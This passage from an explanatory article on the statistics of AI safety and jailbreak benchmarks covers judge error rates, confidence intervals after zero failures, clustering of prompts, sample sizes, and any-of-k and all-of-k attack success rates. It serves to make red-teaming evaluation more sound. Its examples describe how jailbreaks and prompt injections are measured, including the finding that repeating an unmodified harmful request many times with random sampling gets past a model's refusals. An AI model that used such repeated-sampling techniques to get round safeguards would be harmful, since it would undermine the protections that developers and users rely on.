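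StrongREJECT agreed with people better than its predecessors did, but it still made errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The other 78% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe responses that get flagged. One of the attacks used up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, so even a low false-alarm rate would have produced many wrong flags.

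The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, and the judges did little better than chance. The accuracy of one of them, the HarmBench classifier, fell to 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests.

The same classifier did far better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), where it agreed with people on 88.3% of 400 responses. Mu's set included refusals, while the earlier set left out most of the easy cases because another judge had already labeled them safe. Neither figure measures the classifier's general accuracy.

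Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how far the response answers each. Its false-alarm rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. If the lower rate held for a system with a true violation rate of 1%, the observed rate would be about 4.9%, and about four out of five flagged responses would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on a benchmark where most safe responses are flat refusals. But the researchers who built JADES also built one of the two sets, which has 400 responses, so the judge and that set may share assumptions about what counts as a violation.

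Some judges have fewer false alarms but miss more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, 2026) counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it passed three automated tests. On 600 labelled responses, this judge had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%. The miss rate was 33% for biology and 11.4% for hacking, so the same true jailbreak rate would look lower for biology than for hacking.

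A few false alarms have little effect on the leaderboard because it counts a jailbreak only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Misses matter more, since at the overall error rates a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach an observed 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the jailbreaks.

### Whether shared errors cancel

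Maple and colleagues argue that relative grading makes up for part of the judge's error. In relative grading, MLCommons divides each system's violation rate by that of a fixed reference system, and the same judge grades both systems.

A miss rate that is the same for all systems cancels out when a system's rate is divided by the reference system's. If their true rates are 1% and 4%, the ratio stays at 0.25. But false alarms that affect all systems equally pull the ratio towards 1. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and no misses, the observed rates are 5.95% and 8.8%, and the ratio is 0.68. Even a perfect system would have a ratio of 0.57, too high for the grade that requires half the reference rate or less.

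The Resilience Gap is the rate under attack minus the baseline rate, and this subtraction removes false alarms if they are equally common in both conditions. They probably aren't, since Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade than responses to plain prompts. If the false-alarm rate were 5% at baseline and 12% under attack, that difference alone would account for 7 points of the 7.57-point gap.

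Maple and colleagues claim only that grading absorbs part of the common error, and they warn that the judge's errors may vary between systems, hazards and attacks. Their own error rates are far from fitting the benchmark, so this warning deserves more weight than the claim.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates on two models can make a comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

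The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one judge, 1 − a − m (where 0 means no better than chance) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so when the judge is weak, it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but with that judge the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

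Most safety judges are better than that, so the correction would magnify their mismatches less. For the FAR.AI judge, 1 − a − m is 0.74. But even a small mismatch matters when rates are near zero. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of one system's safe responses and 2% of another's, the two systems will appear about a percentage point apart even if they are equally safe. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system, with confidence intervals.

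### Flawed and ambiguous test items

A benchmark can have a floor above zero even with a perfect judge if some of its prompts don't test what they should. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and some developers may see no reason for their models to refuse those questions.

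If a share k of the prompts has this flaw, and a system answers them all as its developer intends, then an otherwise perfect system scores

floor = k + (1 − k)a

With five such prompts in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the floor is about 1.5%. Rogan and Gladen's correction removes only the part caused by the judge's false alarms, because people who label responses by the same rubric will also mark answers to the flawed prompts as violations. A developer could lower the score by making the model refuse these prompts, but this would be over-refusal and wouldn't make the model safer. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend using only requests that most, if not all, developers consider harmful.

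Tests of over-refusal have the same weakness. One set includes a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly so the user can learn the warning signs. Beyer and colleagues class it as ambiguous, because attackers often disguise requests this way and the developer may want the model to refuse.

Responses can be ambiguous too. In an audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people graded 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated only 132 as clearly safe or clearly harmful. The auditors had deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the proportion of ambiguous responses would be lower in an ordinary benchmark. But on the 132 clear cases, two of the automatic judges agreed with the human graders on only 103 and 102.

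A benchmark with two grades has to count partial answers as either safe or violating. If 1% of a system's responses are partial answers, this choice changes its score by one percentage point, which could double a low violation rate.

When a system scores near zero, reviewers can correct both false alarms and flawed prompts with fairly little work, because the judge flags so few responses that people can read them all. In the example of the update that halved the true rate, the judge would flag about 30 responses in 1,000 before the update and 20 after it. Reviewers who read those 50 would confirm about 20 and 10 violations and recover the true 50% reduction. They could also remove flawed prompts from both runs. They wouldn't find the violations that the judge missed, but those don't change the relative reduction if the judge misses the same share before and after.

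## What few or no observed failures can show

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a benchmark covers only a sample of the requests a system could face, so luck affects the result. Claude Opus 5, with its strongest safeguards on, withstood every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. A system that fails in 1% of such scenarios would have a 27% chance of doing the same.

### The upper limit after zero failures

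Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure on another. The probability of no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 129 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, 129 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 2.3%, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

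Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut doctors call the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 129 | 2.30% | 2.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% |

*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained it in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Medical writers had discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the 1983 paper to surgeons in particular, because some were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations.

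*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% limit of 3.5% for the 129 scenarios.

Comparing one system's upper limit with another's observed rate can reverse their ranking, because an upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose system X has no failures in 129 scenarios and system Y has two failures in the same scenarios. A buyer who records X at its upper limit of 2.3% and Y at its observed rate of 1.6% will choose Y, even though Y failed more often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this makes comparisons incoherent.

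### Intervals for small counts

Most published error bars come from the normal approximation:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[v(1 − v)/n]

where v is the observed violation rate. If there are no failures, v is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if the test had proved the system perfect. With one to three failures, the lower end of the interval falls below 0%.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the spread from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every p for which

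|v − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

After zero failures, this works out at 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. The table includes the new versions of the invented systems B and C.

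| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 129 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.9% | 0% to 2.8% |
| 1 of 129 | −0.7% to 2.3% | 0.14% to 4.3% | 0.02% to 4.2% |
| 6 of 1,000 (C) | 0.12% to 1.08% | 0.28% to 1.30% | 0.22% to 1.30% |
| 10 of 1,000 (B) | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

For 0 failures in 129 trials, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of 2.8%, while the rule of three gives 2.3%. The limits differ because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end. A report should state which method it uses.

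*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

That figure is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the approximation does much worse near zero. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of 100-prompt tests produce no failures, and each of those tests gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. The normal interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time with 100 prompts, compared with about 93% with 1,000.

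Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary, but it guarantees at least 95% coverage, and for a safety claim an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow.

### Repeated runs and related prompts

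The attackers in the browser test made ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. Applying the rule of three to 1,290 tests would give an upper limit of 0.23%, a tenth of the limit for 129 tests. But the ten attempts at a scenario share the same web page, task and target, so a system that resists one attempt will probably resist the others.

This effect can be large. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. If each attempt had succeeded independently with that probability, ten attempts per scenario would have breached about 40 of the 129 scenarios, but the attackers breached only 11.

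Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For groups of m tests, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. In the browser test without safeguards, ρ must have been at least about 0.35, which is the value it would have if the successes were spread evenly over the 11 breached scenarios. The design effect was then at least 4.15, so the 1,290 attempts were equivalent to at most 311 independent ones. If attempts were as closely related with the safeguards on, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt would be about 1%. We can't estimate ρ from the clean run because all its results are the same.

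Prompts written from one template cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on a mathematics benchmark that has many variants of each problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The usual error bars stayed almost the same width, so the share of 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

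Estimating ρ from other problems and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the benchmark itself gave only 85% coverage with 10 templates, because it is hard to estimate how much templates differ from so few. The size of the problem varies a lot between benchmarks. Qiu found that templates explained about three-quarters of the variance in the mathematics results, but the source of the code explained only about 3% on a software benchmark. A safety benchmark that applies a handful of jailbreak templates to many requests could be close to either figure.

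Testers also need to count failures and tests in the same unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the violation rate per response.

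### How many prompts a comparison needs

Distinguishing two systems usually takes more tests than setting a limit on one. The standard calculation fixes two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For true rates v₀ and v₁,

prompts per system ≈ 7.85 × [v₀(1 − v₀) + v₁(1 − v₁)] / (v₀ − v₁)²

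where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| True rates | Difference (points) | Prompts per system |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% (A's update) | 10 | 290 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 | 430 |
| 4% and 1% (B's update) | 3 | 420 |
| 2% and 0.6% (C's update) | 1.4 | 1,020 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 | 4,700 |
| 1% and 0.6% (new B and new C) | 0.4 | 7,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.05 | 47,000 |

Halving a rate of 10% takes about 430 prompts per system to detect, and halving a rate of 1% takes about 4,700. At low rates, 1 − v is close to 1, so the formula for a halving simplifies to about 47/v₀. This means the test needs enough prompts for the old system to fail about 47 times.

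As the starting failure rate nears zero, a drop of a given number of percentage points takes fewer prompts to detect, even though a given relative reduction takes more. Detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,250 prompts per system when the starting rate is 30%, but only 430 when it is 10%.

In the invented example, 1,000 prompts give roughly an 80% chance or better of detecting each of the three updates, but only about a 17% chance of showing that C's new version is safer than B's. Kaur estimates that AdvBench's 520 prompts have a 23% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

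Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a difference, because the difficulty of each prompt then affects both scores. In the best case, where the new version fails only on prompts that the old one also failed on, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 1,600 prompts instead of 4,700. Bowyer and colleagues recommend an analysis that accounts for this pairing.

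### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues used the same idea to score whole benchmarks. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best system and the fifth-best with the size of the chance error. If s₁ and s₅ are their scores, written as fractions, then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five systems tie and approaches 0 as they separate. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when its index is 0.7 or more. The index is the same whether it is calculated from safe-response rates or violation rates.

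The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error would divide by n, because otherwise a few very large benchmarks would seem to have almost no chance error. The formula therefore treats a test of 1,000 prompts as if it had 32. Suppose the top five systems on such a test have violation rates between 0.6% and 4%. The best and fifth-best are about five ordinary standard errors apart, which is a clear difference, but R is only 0.91 and the index is 0.44, or "moderate" saturation. If the rates instead run from 0.6% to 1%, the index is 0.97.

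The cut-off of 0.7 has the opposite effect, because it requires R to be below 0.6, whereas Akhtar and colleagues treat systems as statistically similar for any R up to 1.96, where the index is only 0.02. The labels therefore depend heavily on the settings. When the researchers replaced √n with n, or ignored test size, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only about a fifth stayed in the same saturation band (of five). They also found that larger benchmarks tend to be less saturated, which is partly a result of the formula, since R rises with n.

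A high index doesn't show that the best systems are near perfect. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when systems score alike but remain well below the ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found this pattern on most of the writing benchmarks he examined. On a safety benchmark, the index would be 1 both for five systems that all fail 30% of the time and for five that never fail.

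If all five have perfect scores, the formula divides zero by zero. Akhtar and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the index 1 whatever the constant is.

### Ratios and log odds when a count is zero

Adding a constant to the counts is more of a problem for ratios and log odds. Without one, a new version with no failures has log odds of minus infinity. Its relative reduction is 100% whether the old version had one failure or many, and undefined if the old version had none. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* lists several remedies from medicine, including reporting only the absolute difference, using Bayesian methods and adding a constant to the counts.

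The usual constant is a half, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed. With f failures in n tests, the corrected log odds are

ln[(f + 0.5) / (n − f + 0.5)]

*Small sample estimation of log odds ratios* compares adding a half to every count with adding it only when one of the counts is zero. With either method, the result for a test with no failures depends mostly on the number of prompts. The corrected log odds are −5.3 for 100 prompts with no failures and −9.9 for 10,000. The larger test does support a lower failure rate, but a developer could report a larger improvement just by testing the new version on more prompts.

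The choice of constant can also change which system appears to have improved more. Suppose testers run the old and new versions of two more invented systems on 1,000 prompts each. System D goes from 8 failures to none, and system E from 40 to 3. The table shows the fall in log odds.

| Constant added to each count | D | E | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.40 | 2.60 | D |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.49 | D |
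| 1 | 2.21 | 2.37 | E |

The order changes at a constant of about 0.8, and the data can't show which constant is right. Adding 1 amounts to assuming before the test that every violation rate was equally likely, then averaging the rates that remain plausible. Adding a half reflects a different assumption that is also meant to be neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* observes that such assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using real prior information about the rate instead. For a new AI model, that might come from its predecessor's results, although the developer and a sceptical buyer may disagree about how relevant those results are to the new model.

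A confidence interval for the ratio of the failure rates can be calculated without the constant. D's two versions faced the same number of prompts, so if the new version's failure rate were k times the old one's, the probability that any given failure came from the new version would be about k/(1 + k). All eight failures came from the old version. The formula for zero failures in eight tests gives an upper limit of 31% for that probability, which makes k at most 0.45. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that D's update cut failures by at least 55%. The same reasoning for E, with 3 of 43 failures from the new version, gives a cut of at least 79%. The evidence for a large reduction is therefore stronger for E, even though its observed reduction is smaller (92.5% against 100% for D).

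### Likelihood ratios for a clean result

A clean result can also be judged by how far it should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that a system's true violation rate is some value p, and that it is half of that. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For a clean run of n independent prompts,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

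Multiplying the odds in favour of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

When p is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts, since ln(2) / 0.00504 is 137.6, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. Kaur's third figure for a 1% rate, 299 prompts, is instead how long a test must be for a system that fails 1% of the time to have less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It comes from the exact version of the rule of three, solved for n.

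A person who thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, should want those odds cut to a hundredth. That takes 915 prompts without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%.

The same test is much weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are lower. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, observing no failures in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate over the lower. Someone who began with even odds should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%. A system with the higher rate would have no failures in 59% of such tests.

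The approximation also gives the lowest rate at which a clean run of n prompts halves the odds. Setting e^(−np/2) equal to 1/2 gives

p = 2 ln(2) / n

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a run of that length with no failures would not halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, but argues that if one is, developers need other kinds of evidence instead of a larger benchmark.

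These thresholds apply to halvings of the failure rate. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is far better at distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%, because it cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 177. A developer who claims a very large improvement therefore needs fewer prompts to support it.

Observing exactly one failure multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by about 2e^(−np/2). The factor of 2 is there because the higher rate makes any one failure twice as likely, and the exponential term comes from the prompts that the system passed. The table gives the exact factors for 520 prompts.

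| Rates compared | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.9 times in favour of the higher rate |

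When a test of n prompts is used to distinguish a failure rate of p from a rate of p/2, a clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence if np/2 = ln(2) − np/2. This gives p = ln(2)/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run when p is below that value, and weaker when p is above it.

Kaur presents this as a finding in favour of benchmarks because, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is correct, but above 0.27% both results favour the lower rate. A system that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. The comparison doesn't show that a clean run could outweigh a failure that was evidence of danger.

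All of these results assume that the prompts are approximately independent. If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur describes this conversion as a rough guide and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. Clustering makes a run with no violations more likely at any given violation rate, so calculations that ignore it overstate the evidence from such a run.

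Any interval or likelihood ratio covers only attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a product that scored 0.00% in a commissioned test before an independent researcher broke it in most of a small number of attempts.

Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Reducing the odds that much with extra prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe system's failure rate is 0.1% and the safe system's is 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

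The whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt based on earlier responses. To estimate the 90%, testers have to run the campaign against systems they already know are unsafe. Kaur notes that developers often build such systems but almost never publish how often their attacks on these systems succeed.

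## Counting attempts, cost or time until a failure

In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of the attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 32.5% of the scenarios because it had 200 attempts at each. Allowing more attempts moves scores away from zero, which can make the best systems easier to tell apart. It also changes what the score measures and sometimes which system ranks first.

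### Any success within the budget

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

any-of-k rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the any-of-k rate is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392. The table shows the formula's results for the new versions of the three invented systems.

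| Attempts per prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 45% |
| 392 | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The gap between B and C is 0.4 points with one attempt, 18 points with 100, and 0.2 points with 1,000, when both are almost certain to fail. An attempt budget can therefore be too large as well as too small to tell two systems apart. The gap between B and C is widest with 127 attempts, at 18.7 points.

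With that budget of 127 attempts per prompt, testers would need only about 100 prompts per system to tell B from C, compared with 7,800 when each prompt gets one attempt. But they would have to make nearly 13,000 attempts per system instead of 7,800.

Allowing more attempts also increases the effect of the judge's false alarms. A perfectly safe system has an any-of-k rate of 1 − (1 − a)^k if the judge wrongly flags each safe response independently with probability a. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 100 attempts, the any-of-k rate is 39%.

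### Prompts of unequal difficulty

Successes in the coding test clustered, as they did in the browser test, probably because some scenarios are much harder to breach than others. The formula predicts that the attacker would breach about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but it breached 13. The Gray Swan result for Opus 5 is also lower than predicted, at 2.0% within 15 attempts instead of about 3%.

In another invented example, System F fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while System G fails half the time on one prompt in 50 and never on the rest. Both average a 1% failure rate.

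| Attempts per prompt | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 392 | 98% | 2.0% |

For a given average failure rate, the any-of-k rate is highest when all prompts are equally difficult. When they aren't, a tester makes many attempts on prompts that have already failed and many on prompts that never will. Two systems can also swap ranks as k grows. If G had twice as many weak prompts, its one-attempt rate would be 2%, double F's, but F's rate would be higher from the fourth attempt onwards.

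Whether F or G is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request and keeps asking will almost always get it from F and almost never from G. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer and knows where G is weak needs two attempts on average to get one from G.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a similar divergence within a single model. For *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, they sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

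The average hid two opposite changes. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance of success to some prompts that had almost never worked. A small chance adds little to the success rate for one attempt but a lot to the rate over 49 attempts.

### All of k

A stricter rule counts an attack as successful only if it works on all k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^k, which falls as k grows. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) proposed a measure of this kind after noticing that jailbreaks with high published success rates often failed when repeated.

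In the main test, a jailbreak counted as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict on all k runs. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, but did not change the ranking of the attack methods. The most successful method's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the rates didn't fall. The whole decline had come from inconsistent verdicts, so the main test measured how consistent the grading was rather than how reliable the attacks were. In a second procedure, they sent each jailbreak to the model again and kept it only if it worked every time. Requiring ten successes instead of one at this stage raised the share of jailbreaks that later worked in all ten attempts by 12 to 30 percentage points. Their samples were small, and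 in one comparison a single prompt could change the result by 10 points.

All-of-k rates are useful when an attacker needs a reliable tool, such as a jailbreak to build into an automated service. They are poorly suited to secrets that can leak only once, and they push near-zero scores even closer to zero. F's all-of-two rate is 0.01% and G's is 0.5%, so G looks 50 times worse than F by this measure, although F looked about 30 times worse by the any-of-100 rate.

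The word "all" can cause confusion here. "Withstood all ten attempts" means that no attempt succeeded, which is the opposite of an any-of-ten success, while "all ten attempts succeeded" describes a much rarer event. A report should state whether "all" refers to the attacker's successes or the system's.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, what harmful goals and resources the attacker might have, and how the testers combine several attempts into one result. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own probability.

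Comparing a one-attempt rate with an any-of-k rate fails the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two numbers would still measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. The new attack could choose from 392 responses per prompt, while the rival had only one. Over 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The rival's prompts were built over 500 optimisation steps, each producing an intermediate prompt, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would be fairer to count the rival as successful if any of 392 of these prompts worked.

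Repeating a request can also match elaborate jailbreaks. Another study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each but tried the unmodified requests only once, and reported a 31% success rate for those requests on the smallest Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should show that it beats repeating the unmodified request.

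The 160 requests also have a problem with the second condition, valid measurement. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would break no reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

In an experiment from October 2026, described in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested two attack methods on a small open-weight model with 50 harmful requests. The experiment shows how much a change of procedure can alter a ranking.

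| Procedure | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 response for the first method, up to 25 for the second | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: up to 5 responses for each | 66% | 16% |

A 32-point lead for the second method became a 50-point lead for the first. The first method's 66% is below the 85% expected from five independent attempts that each have a 32% chance of success. This again suggests that the requests differed in difficulty.

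The experiment can't show how much of the reversal was due to the number of responses. The revision also cut the second method from five separate searches to one, so it explored fewer starting points as well as producing fewer responses. Nguyen and colleagues ran each procedure once and don't claim statistical significance, though gaps of this size are unlikely to come from the choice of 50 requests alone.

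In a second experiment, they used no jailbreak. Llama 2 failed on none of the 50 unmodified requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 100 times, at the default setting of a popular program for running such models, it failed on 50% of them according to a language-model judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. The figure was 100% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, partly because some responses were incoherent text with no refusal in it.

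A published rate should therefore state the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's newer tracker, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts between 2.3% and 94.3% of the time. The number of turns in a conversation is also a budget, though in Conley and Chang's data the prompts changed along with the number of turns.

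Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget. If testers record every attempt, they can draw the whole curve from one run. For a prompt with n recorded attempts, f of them successful, the estimated any-of-k rate for any k up to n is

1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for a budget of 10 is 19%. The testers average this over all prompts. The formula assumes that the attempts don't build on one another, so it doesn't work for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

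However, the same number of attempts can take different amounts of effort. One method may use hours of computing on each prompt, while another sends the same sentence again.

### Expected attempts

Instead of fixing the budget and counting failures, testers can count the attempts until the first failure. With a constant, independent chance p per attempt, the average is

expected attempts = 1/p

The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the expected number is 100, but half of attackers succeed within 69 attempts, about one in 20 succeeds within five, and about one in 20 needs more than 298.

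Expected attempts have no upper limit, so improvements near a violation rate of zero no longer look small.

| System | Expected attempts | Increase | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 to 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| B | 25 to 100 | 75 | 4 |
| C | 50 to 167 | 117 | 3.3 |

The multiples are the old violation rate divided by the new one, so they rank the updates B, C, A, as relative reduction does. The increases rank them C, B, A. An unbounded scale doesn't settle the choice between absolute and relative change, because the same choice comes up again in the new unit. The increase equals

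1/v₁ − 1/v₀ = (v₀ − v₁) / (v₀v₁)

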